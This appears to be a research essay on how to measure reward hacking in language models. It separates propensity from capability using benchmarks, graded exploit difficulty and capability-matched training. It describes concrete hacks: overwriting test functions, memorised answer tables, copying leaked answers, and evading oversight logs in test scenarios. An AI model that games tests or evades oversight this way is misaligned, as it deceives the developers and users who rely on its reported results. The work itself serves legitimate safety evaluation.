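Item response theory, which testers use to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty, can fit all the levels at once. Its standard curve for the chance that a person answers a question correctly is:

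P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question on the same scale, and a is how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. For hacking, the curve can stand for noticing the exploit, and a factor π in front of it for propensity:

hack rate = π ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Training that raises π multiplies the hack rate by the same factor at every difficulty. Training that raises θ, which here is the model's discovery capability, shifts the curve towards harder exploits. The first row of the worked example fits π = 0.3, a = 1 and θ = 0, with difficulties far below zero for disclosed exploits, 0 for moderate ones and 2.2 for hard ones. Raising θ by 1.6 gives hack rates of 25% on moderate exploits and 11% on hard ones, close to the 24% and 12% in the table.

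The formula also shows why a test must include easy exploits. For exploits far beyond the model's ability, the hack rate is approximately π × e^(a(θ − b)). Doubling π then has the same effect as raising θ by 0.69 ÷ a, so a test made up only of very hard exploits can hardly distinguish greater propensity from greater ability, however many attempts the researchers run. If the hack rate rises by the same ratio at several hard levels, that is evidence of greater propensity only if it also rises by that ratio at the easy levels.

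*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar concern with an item response model for propensities such as risk aversion. They argue that evaluations confuse propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty. To avoid this, they wrote roughly 250 easy questions for each trait, so that a wrong answer would reflect the model's leaning more than its ability. Each question has a band of acceptable propensity, because a model can be too cautious or too reckless to answer well. Removing the band's upper limit turns the formula back into the ordinary ability curve. Hacking needs only that simpler curve, since more willingness never leads to fewer hacks.

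The results give modest support for separating propensity from capability. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, adding propensity ratings to capability ratings improved predictions for ten of twelve models of which questions they would get right. The average gain across the twelve was only 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and on familiar benchmarks it was too small to distinguish from chance.

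They also deliberately shifted each model's propensity with seven grades of system prompt, from one extreme to the other, and for most models and traits the estimates followed the prompts closely. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* recommends the same procedure for other traits. It would be a good check on a fitted hacking curve, because looser or stricter instructions should change π but leave θ roughly the same. If the skill estimate changes a lot with the wording of the prompt, the fitted model is not separating skill from propensity.

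### Six hiding places for one answer

Roth and colleagues have run the nearest thing to a graded test, though on ordinary models and without a trained model to compare them with. In their experiment with the hidden answer to a word game, Wordle, they used six levels of difficulty:

| Level | Location of the answer file |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the home directory, and the prompt gives its location |
| 1 | In the home directory among decoy files |
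| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level |
| 4 | In a denser file system with more decoy folders and files |
| 5 | As dense as level 4, with the file encrypted and the key in another folder |

Five models played 30 times at each level, and opening the file counted as a hack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked steadily less often as the level rose. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time the prompt gave its location, but never hacked above level 0.

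The drop probably reflects a lack of search, since both models could list a directory. Their behaviour elsewhere in the benchmark supports this. At level 2, the default setting, Qwen opened hidden answer files in 12% of its runs across the single-player games, and Kimi did so in 1.8%. In two-player games, they read a file containing the opponent's secret instructions in 28.6% and 31.4% of runs respectively. The two-player prompt mentions a folder with summaries of earlier matches, which gives the model a legitimate reason to browse, and the secret file is nearby. The single-player prompt says only that the model has access to the user's files.

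Most of this scale therefore measures how far a model will search. From level 1 to level 4, the model has to list and open more folders but needs hardly any more insight. Level 5 adds an execution step, for which the model has a decryption tool. Suppose training gave Qwen the habit of listing its home directory at the start of every task. Its rate at level 1 could jump from 0% to nearly 100%, which would look like a huge gain in discovery capability even though the model could have found the file all along. To grade discovery, researchers would need flaws that a model can overlook even after it opens the right file. The benchmark has some, which are bugs in the games' source code. Roth and colleagues note that some of these bugs are easier to find and exploit than others, but they did not grade them.

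### Keeping the task equally hard

A model's reasons to cheat change when the task changes, so researchers have to vary the exploit and hold the task constant. Roth and colleagues kept Wordle the same while they moved the answer file. When they made the games harder, such as by cutting the number of Wordle guesses from six to two, hack rates mostly rose. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* bases its detection method on the same idea, that hacking happens when the exploit is easier than the task. Hacking then depends on the gap between the two difficulties, so a model may hack more at a level with harder exploits because the tasks there are also harder.

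Thaman measured how much this can distort a comparison of two models. Each task in the benchmark has a standard version and a hard one with more data, tighter limits and more decoys, but the same exploits. A successful honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models hacked more on the hard versions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.6% to 3.9%, so R1-Zero hacked 23 times as often as V3 on the standard tasks but less than 6 times as often on the hard ones.

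If the easy exploits were in standard tasks and the hard exploits in hard tasks, the ratio between these two models would shrink with exploit difficulty for reasons unrelated to finding exploits. The simplest protection is to put each level of exploit into its own copy of the same task. Where that isn't possible, each level should have tasks that both models solve about equally often when no exploit is available.

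### Which loophole training finds first

Exploit difficulty also influences which exploits a model picks up during reinforcement learning. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted before training which of several loopholes a model would exploit first. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems, and a second language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a stray punctuation mark or a bare claim to be right. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this sort and calculated for each one:

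exposure = 256 × share of the starting model's responses that show the pattern × share of problems on which the judge accepts it

The model writes 256 responses in each training step, so exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of these patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some of them replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data, and they rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judge accepted it. They then ran 36 main training runs with seven judges.

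In all 12 runs where the model began to exploit a loophole, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's sampling frequency alone in 2. In one later run, the researchers compared two patterns. The first made up 2.5% of the starting model's responses, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, giving an exposure of 4.3. The second made up 0.7% of responses and had an acceptance rate of 86%, giving an exposure of 1.5. The model exploited the first pattern from step 40, although the judge accepted the second more often.

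Exposure predicts only which exploit comes first. In that same run, the second pattern later overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often and the model still produced it occasionally. Exploitation also depended on task difficulty, occurring only on problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries and never on those it had solved five to seven times. On hard problems, few responses in a group earn any reward, so the training method gives each accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much weight.

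Lyu and colleagues call the sampling frequency the model's propensity, but this differs from propensity as willingness to use a known exploit. A model may rarely produce a pattern because it doesn't know the judge would accept it, or because it knows and declines. In the three-step formula, sampling frequency combines noticing and use, and the judge's acceptance rate takes the place of success. The fine-tuning taught the model to write certain strings more often without telling it anything about the judge, so the frequency could rise with no change in what the model knew about the loophole.

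How often a model produces an exploit depends on both its ability to find the exploit and its tendency to use it. Mixing the two is fine for predicting training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model produces and the judge rewards, regardless of why the model produced it. But in a transfer test, the mixture would make it unclear which of the two had changed. If the starting model produces a held-out exploit in 1% of attempts and the trained model in 10%, the trained model could be ten times better at finding it or ten times more inclined to use it.

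The sampling method is still useful for telling rare exploits from absent ones. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting model on each set of problems. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its true rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, a much tighter bound than thirty failures give. Their evidence about which loophole comes first is limited to one small model, 300 training steps and patterns the researchers planted, so it is unclear how well exposure predicts the exploits a large model finds unaided.

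### Difficulty depends on the attacker

An exploit's measured difficulty depends on the attacker as well as the exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with automatic tests that check the fixes. The attacker had to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. It saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, labelled as the solution it must not submit. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a patch passed the tests and a separate program showed that the patch behaved differently from the official fix on some input.

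Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 in three runs, an average of 57.8%. A patch that behaves differently from the official fix can still be a legitimate alternative, so Rajan also calculated the rates using only differences that appeared on inputs described in the bug report. This lowered them to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Both models were told to hack, so a difference in willingness is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

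The result also depended on the information given to the attacker. Without the excerpt from the official fix, Sonnet 5.5's average fell to 32.0%. Of the 91 patches that passed the tests in that condition, 28 were the official fix itself. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable, the only passing patches were correct. A transfer test that labels exploits by whether an attacker passes, without checking what the patch does, would therefore count some correct fixes as exploits.

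Repeated runs give a rough scale of how hard exploits are to find. Rajan's totals imply that Sonnet 5.5 hacked 21 tasks in all three runs, 8 in two, 6 in one and 14 in none. This would sort the tasks into four levels, but each run allowed the attacker only a handful of patches per task, and a task hacked in one of three runs might be hacked in two of the next three.

This scale mixes the difficulty of the exploit with the difficulty of the task. On average, 134 publicly submitted systems passed 63.5% of the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run, and 25.7% of the rest. Much of the gap arises because a task has to be passable before anyone can hack it. If a researcher used the hacked tasks as the level with the easiest exploits, those tasks would also be the easiest to solve honestly, so a model would have less reason to cheat on them.

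### Who should grade the exploits

A researcher could grade exploits by how often the model under test fails to use them, but these grades would mislead in two ways. First, some exploits would look hard by chance. Suppose a model uses each of 100 equally difficult exploits half the time, and the researcher gives it two attempts at each. It will use about 25 of them twice and about 25 never. If the researcher labels those last 25 hard and tests the same model again, its hack rate on them will rise from 0% to about 50% without any training. Measuring the starting rate on fresh attempts removes this error.

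Fresh attempts don't help with the other problem, that a model may fail to hack because it is reluctant. Suppose a model always notices two kinds of flaw, one whose use seems harmless and one whose use is blatant cheating, and it exploits them in 40% and 4% of attempts. A researcher grading by hack rate would rate the second kind as hard to find. If training then removed the model's reluctance, it would exploit both in 40% of attempts. The "easy" rate would stay the same and the "hard" rate would rise tenfold, as if the model had become better at finding exploits, although it had never missed a flaw. Grading with the trained model would be no better, because it would rate the exploits it had just learned as easy.

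Exploits can be graded with other models that are told to hack and are not part of the comparison. At least one of them should be as strong as the trained model. If Sonnet 4 had done all the grading on Rajan's tasks, 38 of the 49 would have counted as unexploitable, and Sonnet 5.5 would have hacked at least 17 of those in a single run. Leaving these tasks out would remove the hardest exploits, where any improvement in the ability to find exploits should be largest.

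Exploit designers can also set the difficulty levels in advance, as Roth and colleagues did. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each question on a written scale with examples, so the ratings did not depend on the tested models' results. A similar scale for exploits could be based on how many files a model must read, or on whether the flaw is visible in the code or appears only when the code runs. Designers can misjudge what a model finds hard, so their levels need checking against the results of independent attackers.

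When the order of difficulty differs between models, one scale may not be enough. In Roth and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs in the games' code in only 8% of runs and read the opponent's instructions in 34.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited the bugs in 36% and never read the instructions. No single ranking of those two exploits fits both models, whether the cause is skill, scruples or search habits. EleutherAI's library has the same drawback, because its 26 kinds of exploit, which range from trivial to fairly hard, differ in much more than difficulty. A curve is easier to interpret if all its levels are versions of a single exploit, like the answer file in Wordle or the plain and encoded hints that OpenAI's o3 received. Researchers can then fit a separate curve for each kind of exploit and see whether training moved the curves in the same way.

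## Comparing models of equal coding ability

Two models can face the same exploit but differ in how much they need it, because one may be able to solve the task without cheating. Greater coding ability improves a model's skill at exploits but reduces its need for them, so the two effects can cancel out.

Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks and hacks a quarter of the rest. Its hack rate is a quarter of 40%, or 10%. After training it solves 80% and hacks half of the rest, which again gives 10%. A transfer test that reports only the overall rate would show no change, although the model has become twice as likely to hack when it can't solve the task. For a model that cheats only when stuck:

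hack rate = (1 − solve rate) × P(hack, given stuck)

| | Solve rate | Hacks when stuck | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| After, if both changed | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| After, if only coding improved | 80% | 25% | 5% |
| After, if only hacking when stuck increased | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The hack rate halves in the third row only because training made cheating less necessary, but a developer might conclude that training had made the model more honest.

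The formula corrects only for need, so the rise from 25% to 50% could still come from greater skill or greater willingness.

### Need during training

A model's solve rate also affects how much hacking it learns. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A flaw in the scoring let the model replace the function that tested its answer. The model earned 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled.

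When hacking emerged, the model was solving about 35% of the problems. At that rate, an honest attempt that compiles scores 1.55 points on average, while successfully replacing the tests scores 3.5. If the model solved 80%, an honest attempt would average 2.9, only 0.6 less than the exploit. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that adding easier problems to the training set reduced hacking, both with and without a monitor that penalised it.

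Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, derive why the training method also gives an exploit more weight on hard problems, as it did in the runs by Lyu and colleagues. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning used in this environment, generates a group of answers to each problem and strengthens an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. In a group of K answers of which k pass the flawed test, the push towards an undetected hack is:

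push = √((K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (Kk))

With 16 answers per problem, a hack gets a normalized advantage of 3.75 if it is the only passing answer, but 0.97 if half the group passes. Two models that start training with different coding ability may therefore learn different amounts of hacking from the same loopholes, even if they are equally inclined to hack.

### The matched design

Capability matching removes the difference in need by comparing models that solve unexploitable tasks equally well. A full version has five steps:

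1. Prepare two versions of the training environments, one with the loopholes and one with the loopholes closed. The tasks and the rest of the scoring stay the same.
2. Train one copy of the starting model in each version, and save checkpoints throughout. The results are a loophole model and a clean model.
3. Measure the solve rate of each checkpoint on new tasks that have no known exploit.
4. Choose a checkpoint of the clean model with the same solve rate as the loophole model.
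5. Run both on the held-out exploitable environments, with the same prompts and graders, and compare their hack rates.

If two models each solve 60% of the tasks, both are stuck on the other 40%, so a gap in their hack rates has to come from what they do when stuck.

Saving checkpoints matters because the two runs seldom end with equal ability. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained solved fewer problems properly as it hacked more, whereas a clean model would probably have kept improving. By the end, the clean model would have needed exploits far less often, and a researcher who compared only the final models would mistake that difference for hacking learned from the loopholes.

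Measurement error limits how closely two models can be matched on coding ability. On 200 tasks, a measured solve rate of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so two models that both score 60% could have true solve rates nearly 10 points apart. If both hack a quarter of the tasks they can't solve, that difference alone would produce a gap of about 2.5 points in their hack rates. Researchers who pick the best match from dozens of checkpoints should remeasure its solve rate on fresh tasks, since some checkpoints will match by luck.

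Two models with the same average score can also have different strengths. One might solve every easy task and no hard ones, while another solves 60% of each. If most of the held-out exploits are in hard tasks, the first model is less able to pass those tasks without them. Researchers can have each model attempt every held-out task several times with its loophole closed, then compare hack rates only on tasks that both models solve about equally often. Roth and colleagues' hack-free win rates are a similar measure for games.

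### Experiments with a clean model

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier account of the LeetCode environment, includes the first three steps. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with the loophole and, as a baseline, without it. In the prompt, they named the function that would test the answer but did not mention that the model could replace it. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the tests and failed the real ones. To measure coding ability, they tested every model on problems with the loophole closed.

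The starting model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. On the evaluation problems, the loophole model hacked in about 79% of attempts, while the starting model and the clean model hacked in roughly 0%. The researchers did not choose checkpoints with equal solve rates, but a difference in solve rates could hardly explain so large a gap, because the starting model failed most of the problems and still almost never cheated. (The threshold that Wong and colleagues set for a collapse in performance implies that it solved about 12%.)

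The comparison shows that the loophole caused the hacking. Like the patched control in *Shallow Beliefs*, though, it leaves open whether the models differ in their willingness to hack or in how much they have practised the exploit. The clean model might have replaced the tests just as readily if it had realised that it could. The evaluation was also a narrow test of transfer. It used different names for the test function so that the model could not rely on memorising one, but the exploit was otherwise the same as in training.

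The result also depended on coding ability because an attempt with a correct answer did not count as a hack. In another 14% of attempts, the loophole model replaced the tests but answered correctly, so it tampered with the tests in about 93% of attempts, whether or not it was stuck. If it had solved half of the problems and tampered just as often, its hack rate would have been about 47%. For a model like this, the share of attempts that include tampering is a better measure, and the formula that assumes models cheat only when stuck doesn't apply.

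The clean model was an imperfect standard for coding skill, because models trained with the loophole and a penalty for every true hack solved more problems and ended up hacking about 0% of the time. The researchers wondered whether something like attempted hacking happens even without a loophole, since a model could waste effort redefining tests in ways that are hard to detect. The penalised models would be a useful second control because they trained in the same exploitable environment as the loophole model.

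The runs also varied widely. In most runs with a monitor, training either prevented hacking or ended with the model hacking 40 to 60% of the time, and *Steering RL Training* warns that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. Wong and colleagues later repeated every setup ten times. A matched comparison needs similar repetition to show whether the loophole model differs more from the clean model than two loophole models differ from each other.

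#### Matching on reward

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* also trains models in clean environments, but matches them with other models differently. It first trains models on mathematics and coding tasks without loopholes. It then trains others on the same tasks with loopholes, stopping each one when its reward exceeds that of its clean counterpart. In some mathematics tasks, the prompt includes the answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In others, the checker accepts any negative number.

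Models that earn equal reward can differ in coding ability. If a clean model solves 60% of the problems, a loophole model could reach 61% by solving 10% and hacking 51% (invented figures). Selecting models by reward suited the researchers' aim of producing models that definitely hack, which they needed to test a detector. In this example, a transfer test that selected models the same way would compare a model that codes well with one that codes poorly.

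The researchers' method for labelling hacks, which they call a counterfactual test, is the more useful part for measuring propensity. When the check was flawed, they marked the same answer again with a check that had no flaw. When the prompt leaked the correct answer, they replaced it in the prompt with a wrong one and tested whether the model still succeeded. They consider this stricter than removing the leaked answer.

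Testing a model on each problem with the leaked answer removed, and again with a wrong answer in its place, would show whether it needed the leak or chose to use it. If the model solves the problem without the leak but copies the wrong answer, it took the shortcut despite being able to solve the problem. If it fails without the leak and copies the wrong answer, it may have cheated because it was stuck. One Qwen2.5-3B model that had learned to copy leaked answers failed both when the researchers removed them and when they replaced them, so at the end of training it depended on the leak.

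An appendix also shows why comparing models after equal amounts of training is a poor substitute for matching. The leaked answer appeared either directly or as a calculation of up to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. Qwen2.5-7B reached nearly full reward within a few training steps when the answer appeared directly and took longer as the calculation grew, although every version ended near full reward. After the same number of training steps, one model might therefore be hacking constantly while another is still solving problems.

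### Evidence from different models

Most published comparisons use models that companies have already released, where nobody can train a clean counterpart. The strongest of these are pairs that happen to have similar success rates. Thaman reports both measures for 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
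| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |

Coding ability doesn't determine how often a model uses exploits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them far more often than DeepSeek-V3, even though it succeeded slightly more often and so should have needed them slightly less. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had even closer success rates, but only o3 used exploits. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rates is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

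These success rates can be higher than solve rates on unexploitable tasks, because Thaman scores success and exploitation separately and a run can count as both, as when o3 copied precomputed answers. However, closing the loopholes hardly lowered average success, so exploits probably inflated it very little.

Thaman argues that the benchmark measures propensity because its tasks have honest solutions, whereas impossible tasks measure the capability to fabricate. But an honest solution makes cheating a choice only for a model that has noticed the exploit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training may have made it better at reading a grader's code or more inclined to explore the files, and nobody asked DeepSeek-V3 to hack to see what it could do. The two models have similar success rates, which rules out a difference in their need to cheat as the main cause but leaves the other explanations open. Thaman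 also points out that the more reasoning-focused models hack more at each of four companies, but the success rate also rises from GPT-4o to o3.

The smaller gaps that *SpecBench* reports for stronger models don't show that stronger models hack less, because the gap would shrink with ability even if no model ever cheated. Nearly every model passes almost all of the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores is roughly the share of hidden tests that a model fails, and weaker programmers fail more of them. In one case, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts worked separately but failed in combination. *SpecBench* reports that the agent that wrote it was not deliberately hacking, and that deliberate exploits were rare.

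The most blatant cheat in *SpecBench* also shows that an agent's setup can influence the result as much as the model does. Asked for a compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The surrounding search program kept the table because it had the higher visible score. This procedure would make a model that cheated once in many attempts look like a habitual cheater.

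Deliberate cheating is easier to identify in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), where agents worked on 154 hard programming problems in folders that let them read and edit the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as the share of solved problems rose. Across all the models tested, there was no significant trend in hacking over time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for hacking on problems with sound tests.

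Gabor and colleagues caution that the fall may not mean that newer models cheat less. Their problem set is fixed, and a model that can solve most of it has little reason to cheat there, so the hacking may have moved to harder tasks. Their separate tests of the companies' own coding agents allow a rough correction for how often each agent had reason to cheat. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex running GPT-5 solved 112 honestly and wrote memorised answers in 1, while Claude Code running Sonnet 4 solved 61 honestly and wrote memorised answers in 3. Claude Code's rate is three times as high across all 145 problems, but among the problems that each agent did not solve honestly, the rates are 3.0% for Codex and 3.6% for Claude Code.

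One hack against three is too few to do more than illustrate the correction. The definition of a hack also affects the rates more than the adjustment does. Gabor and colleagues did not count partial solutions tuned to do well on the tests, such as always answering zero for large inputs. If these also counted, the rates would be about 6% for Codex and 39% for Claude.

Results on nine problems with faulty tests suggest that GPT-5's low cheating rate depends partly on its ability. These tests rejected some valid answers, so an honest solution could fail. GPT-5 wrote memorised answers in four of the nine problems and Sonnet 4 in three, whereas both did so in about 2% or less of the other problems. When skill was not enough to pass, GPT-5, the stronger model, cheated at least as often as Sonnet 4.

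Researchers can avoid the ceiling that worries Gabor and colleagues by choosing tasks separately for each model, so that every model solves, for example, half of its own set. The models would then have equal need to exploit the tests, although they would face different tasks. The researchers would have to plant the same exploits in every set, because otherwise stronger models would also face different exploits from weaker ones.

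### Equal solve rates and unequal exploit skill

Two models that solve the same share of tasks may differ greatly in their skill at finding exploits. Suppose both solve 60% of tasks, and on the rest they use a quarter of the exploits they notice, always successfully. The clean model notices an exploit in 20% of the tasks it can't solve, and the loophole model, after thousands of rewarded hacks, notices one in 60%. The clean model then hacks 2% of all tasks and the loophole model 6%, even though they have the same solve rate and are equally willing to hack.

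Two models with equal solve rates probably still differ in their ability to find exploits, because only one of them has practiced with loopholes. EleutherAI's Qwen models became better at hacking on request without hacking much more when nobody asked, and a solve rate would not have detected that change. Researchers could also match the models on how often they succeed when asked to hack, but the clean model may not reach the loophole model's level at any checkpoint. In that case, they could give both models a neutral hint about the loophole at the checkpoint where their solve rates match, so that the remaining gap in hacking depends less on the ability to find exploits.

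Comparing one model with itself under two prompts holds all its skills constant, as in the tests of GPT-5 with looser and stricter instructions. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B with prompts that described the loophole, and both models exploited it nearly every time. When the researchers removed the description at test time, hacking almost disappeared. The weights were the same in both tests, so a difference in coding ability can't explain the drop, although the description may have helped the models recall the exploit as well as making its use seem acceptable. However, this kind of comparison measures the effect of a prompt, while a transfer test is meant to measure the effect of training.

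Solve rate can be a misleading measure of coding ability because it also depends on effort. In some runs of *Steering RL Training*, correct answers became rarer late in training as the model came to rely on replacing the tests. Such a model may submit careless solutions even when the loophole is closed, so its solve rate would understate its ability. The clean checkpoint matched to it would then be a weaker programmer, probably worse at carrying out exploits too, and researchers would mistake that difference in skill for a difference in the tendency to reward hack. They can check for this by telling both models that nothing in their answers can alter the tests and seeing whether the loophole model's solve rate rises.

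### When ability is part of the effect

Matching models on coding ability can also remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. If training with loopholes teaches a model to read test code closely, that skill could help it both solve tasks and find exploits. Comparing models at equal solve rates would then leave out the extra hacking that came from the skill, even though training caused it. Statisticians call a variable like this a mediator because part of the cause's effect passes through it.

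The choice of comparison can change the answer considerably. Suppose a loophole model solves 50% of its tasks after 200 training steps and hacks 12% of the held-out environments (all figures invented):

| Comparison model | Solve rate | Hack rate | Gap to the loophole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 4% | 8 points |
| Clean model after 200 steps | 70% | 4.5% | 7.5 points |
| Clean model at equal solve rate | 50% | 7.5% | 4.5 points |

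The 8 points are the whole effect of training, which is the figure a developer needs when deciding whether to release the model. The clean model after 200 steps shows what would have happened if the developer had closed the loopholes. Its hack rate is low partly because its solve rate is higher, so closing the loopholes would have reduced hacking partly by letting the model learn to program. Matching attributes 3.5 of the 8 points to ordinary progress in coding, which also made the clean model better at exploits.

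The matched gap of 4.5 points comes closest to measuring propensity, but the true difference could be smaller or larger. The gap is too large if it still includes exploit skill that only the loophole model practised. It is too small if solving more tasks makes a model more prone to cheat, for instance because training rewards a general drive to get tasks to pass.

Checkpoints matched on solve rate may differ in how long they trained as well as in what they trained on. For example, the clean model might reach 50% after 90 steps and the loophole model after 200. Longer training could change how much a model reasons before answering or how thoroughly it explores its files, and either could affect hacking. Researchers can test for this by comparing two clean checkpoints with similar solve rates but different amounts of training. If their hack rates differ, the amount of training affects hacking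 independently of solve rate, and part of the gap between the matched models may not be due to loopholes.

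## What existing transfer studies show about the two explanations

Most transfer studies compare a trained model only with the model it started from, so they don't control for coding ability or skill at exploits. Some of their held-out tests still separate the two explanations better than others. If the prompt reveals the exploit and using it takes no skill, the starting model could have hacked as easily as the trained one, so a rise in the hack rate points to a greater tendency to hack. If the model has to search for the exploit, the rise could come from either a greater tendency to hack or a greater ability to find exploits.

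### Tests that put the exploit in view

In 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of flawed tasks and tested it on four others, in what they called the first study of how reward hacking generalises. All eight sets consisted of short multiple-choice questions. The training sets rewarded behaviour such as agreeing with the user's opinion or picking the option that the grader had said would earn the most points. The test sets rewarded more serious misbehaviour. In one of them, the model chose between a sound program that failed a faulty test and a program that passed it by listing the expected answers.

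The model wrote five answers to each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, it hacked the test sets 2.6 times as often as before, on average. The rate rose 19 percentage points on the choice between programs, but only 1 point on a set in which an email assistant could hide a message accusing it of misconduct.

Execution skill can't explain the rise, because the model only had to pick an option. The researchers had also dropped more sophisticated exploits because GPT-3.5 Turbo failed at them even when prompted to hack. Skill at discovering exploits is harder to rule out. The prompt for the two programs says that only the tests decide the score, but the email prompt doesn't mention a score, so the model has to infer why it might hide the message. After training, the model's reasoning also referred more often to how its answer would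 be evaluated. That could reflect a stronger tendency to seek reward, or a habit of thinking about the grader that helps the model notice exploits.

A second experiment suggests that some of the rise was unrelated to hacking. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on example answers and found that even honest examples raised the hack rate in most settings. They suggest that any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that practice may have helped the model understand this type of question. Examples of hacks raised the rate by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 over the better of two baselines, honest examples and no training. The 2.6-fold rise is relative to the starting model alone, so it probably overstates the effect of rewarding hacks.

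#### From minor to serious harm

In a later experiment with GPT-4.1, the prompt again contained everything the model needed, but the exploits took more work. The researchers used language models to write 8,993 tasks, each with a list of commands and a full description of how the reward is calculated. In one task, an AI pilots a drone for a fire brigade and earns a point for every hot spot its camera finds. It can earn more by lighting fires with the drone's torch and escape the penalty by deleting the torch from the flight log. Every prompt includes a statement that such behaviour is forbidden, so the model can't mistake the description for an instruction.

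The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks in which a hack does only minor harm, using answers that earn the maximum reward. On tasks where hacking does serious harm and the model has to evade oversight, its hack rate rose from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks contained no oversight at all, the rate on such tasks still rose from 23% to 50%, although the model had seen no examples of evasion. (Both starting rates appear to describe the same model on the same kind of task, so a few points of any difference may be noise.)

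This could mean that the model became more willing to hack, since the training and test tasks were designed to differ in harm. It could also reflect skill, because the training answers taught the model to read scoring rules closely and pick the commands that earn the most, which applies equally to tasks with serious harm. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gained less, and it showed no significant rise when it had to generalise to both serious harm and oversight. This fits the skill explanation, though a larger model might also generalise a change in willingness more broadly. The starting model's hack rate on minor-harm tasks would help to decide between the two explanations. If it already hacked those tasks often, it had the skill but was less willing to use it when the harm was serious.

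Half of the test tasks were unhackable, so misbehavior on them gives something close to a false-alarm rate. The researchers did not find that the fine-tuned models misbehaved on these tasks too, so training had not made them break rules indiscriminately. More hacking on the hackable tasks without more misbehavior on the unhackable ones could mean that GPT-4.1 got better at telling which hacks would work. It could also mean that GPT-4.1 could always tell and became more willing to use them. The unhackable tasks are also less reliable. Human checkers found that 16 of 25 worked as intended, compared with 22 of 25 hackable ones.

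On the same tasks, willingness to hack can vary widely between models that nobody has trained to do it. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked more than half of the tasks that involved serious harm and oversight, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 hacked fewer than 10%. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the newer models' low rates. They may be less willing to cheat, or may recognise the tasks as tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also stayed below 10%, wrote in 10 of 15 reasoning samples that it was in an alignment test. But Gemini 3 Pro did so in 8 of 15 and hacked anyway, often reasoning that simulated harm doesn't matter.

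#### Harmless hacks as training data

School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Taylor and colleagues (2025), contains more than a thousand examples of hacks on short, low-stakes tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. Many of the tasks don't involve computers. Models fine-tuned on these examples hacked much more often than the original models in a range of test environments, some more realistic and some with more blatant exploits. Taylor and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on honest answers to the same requests, which helps separate the effect of the hacks from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

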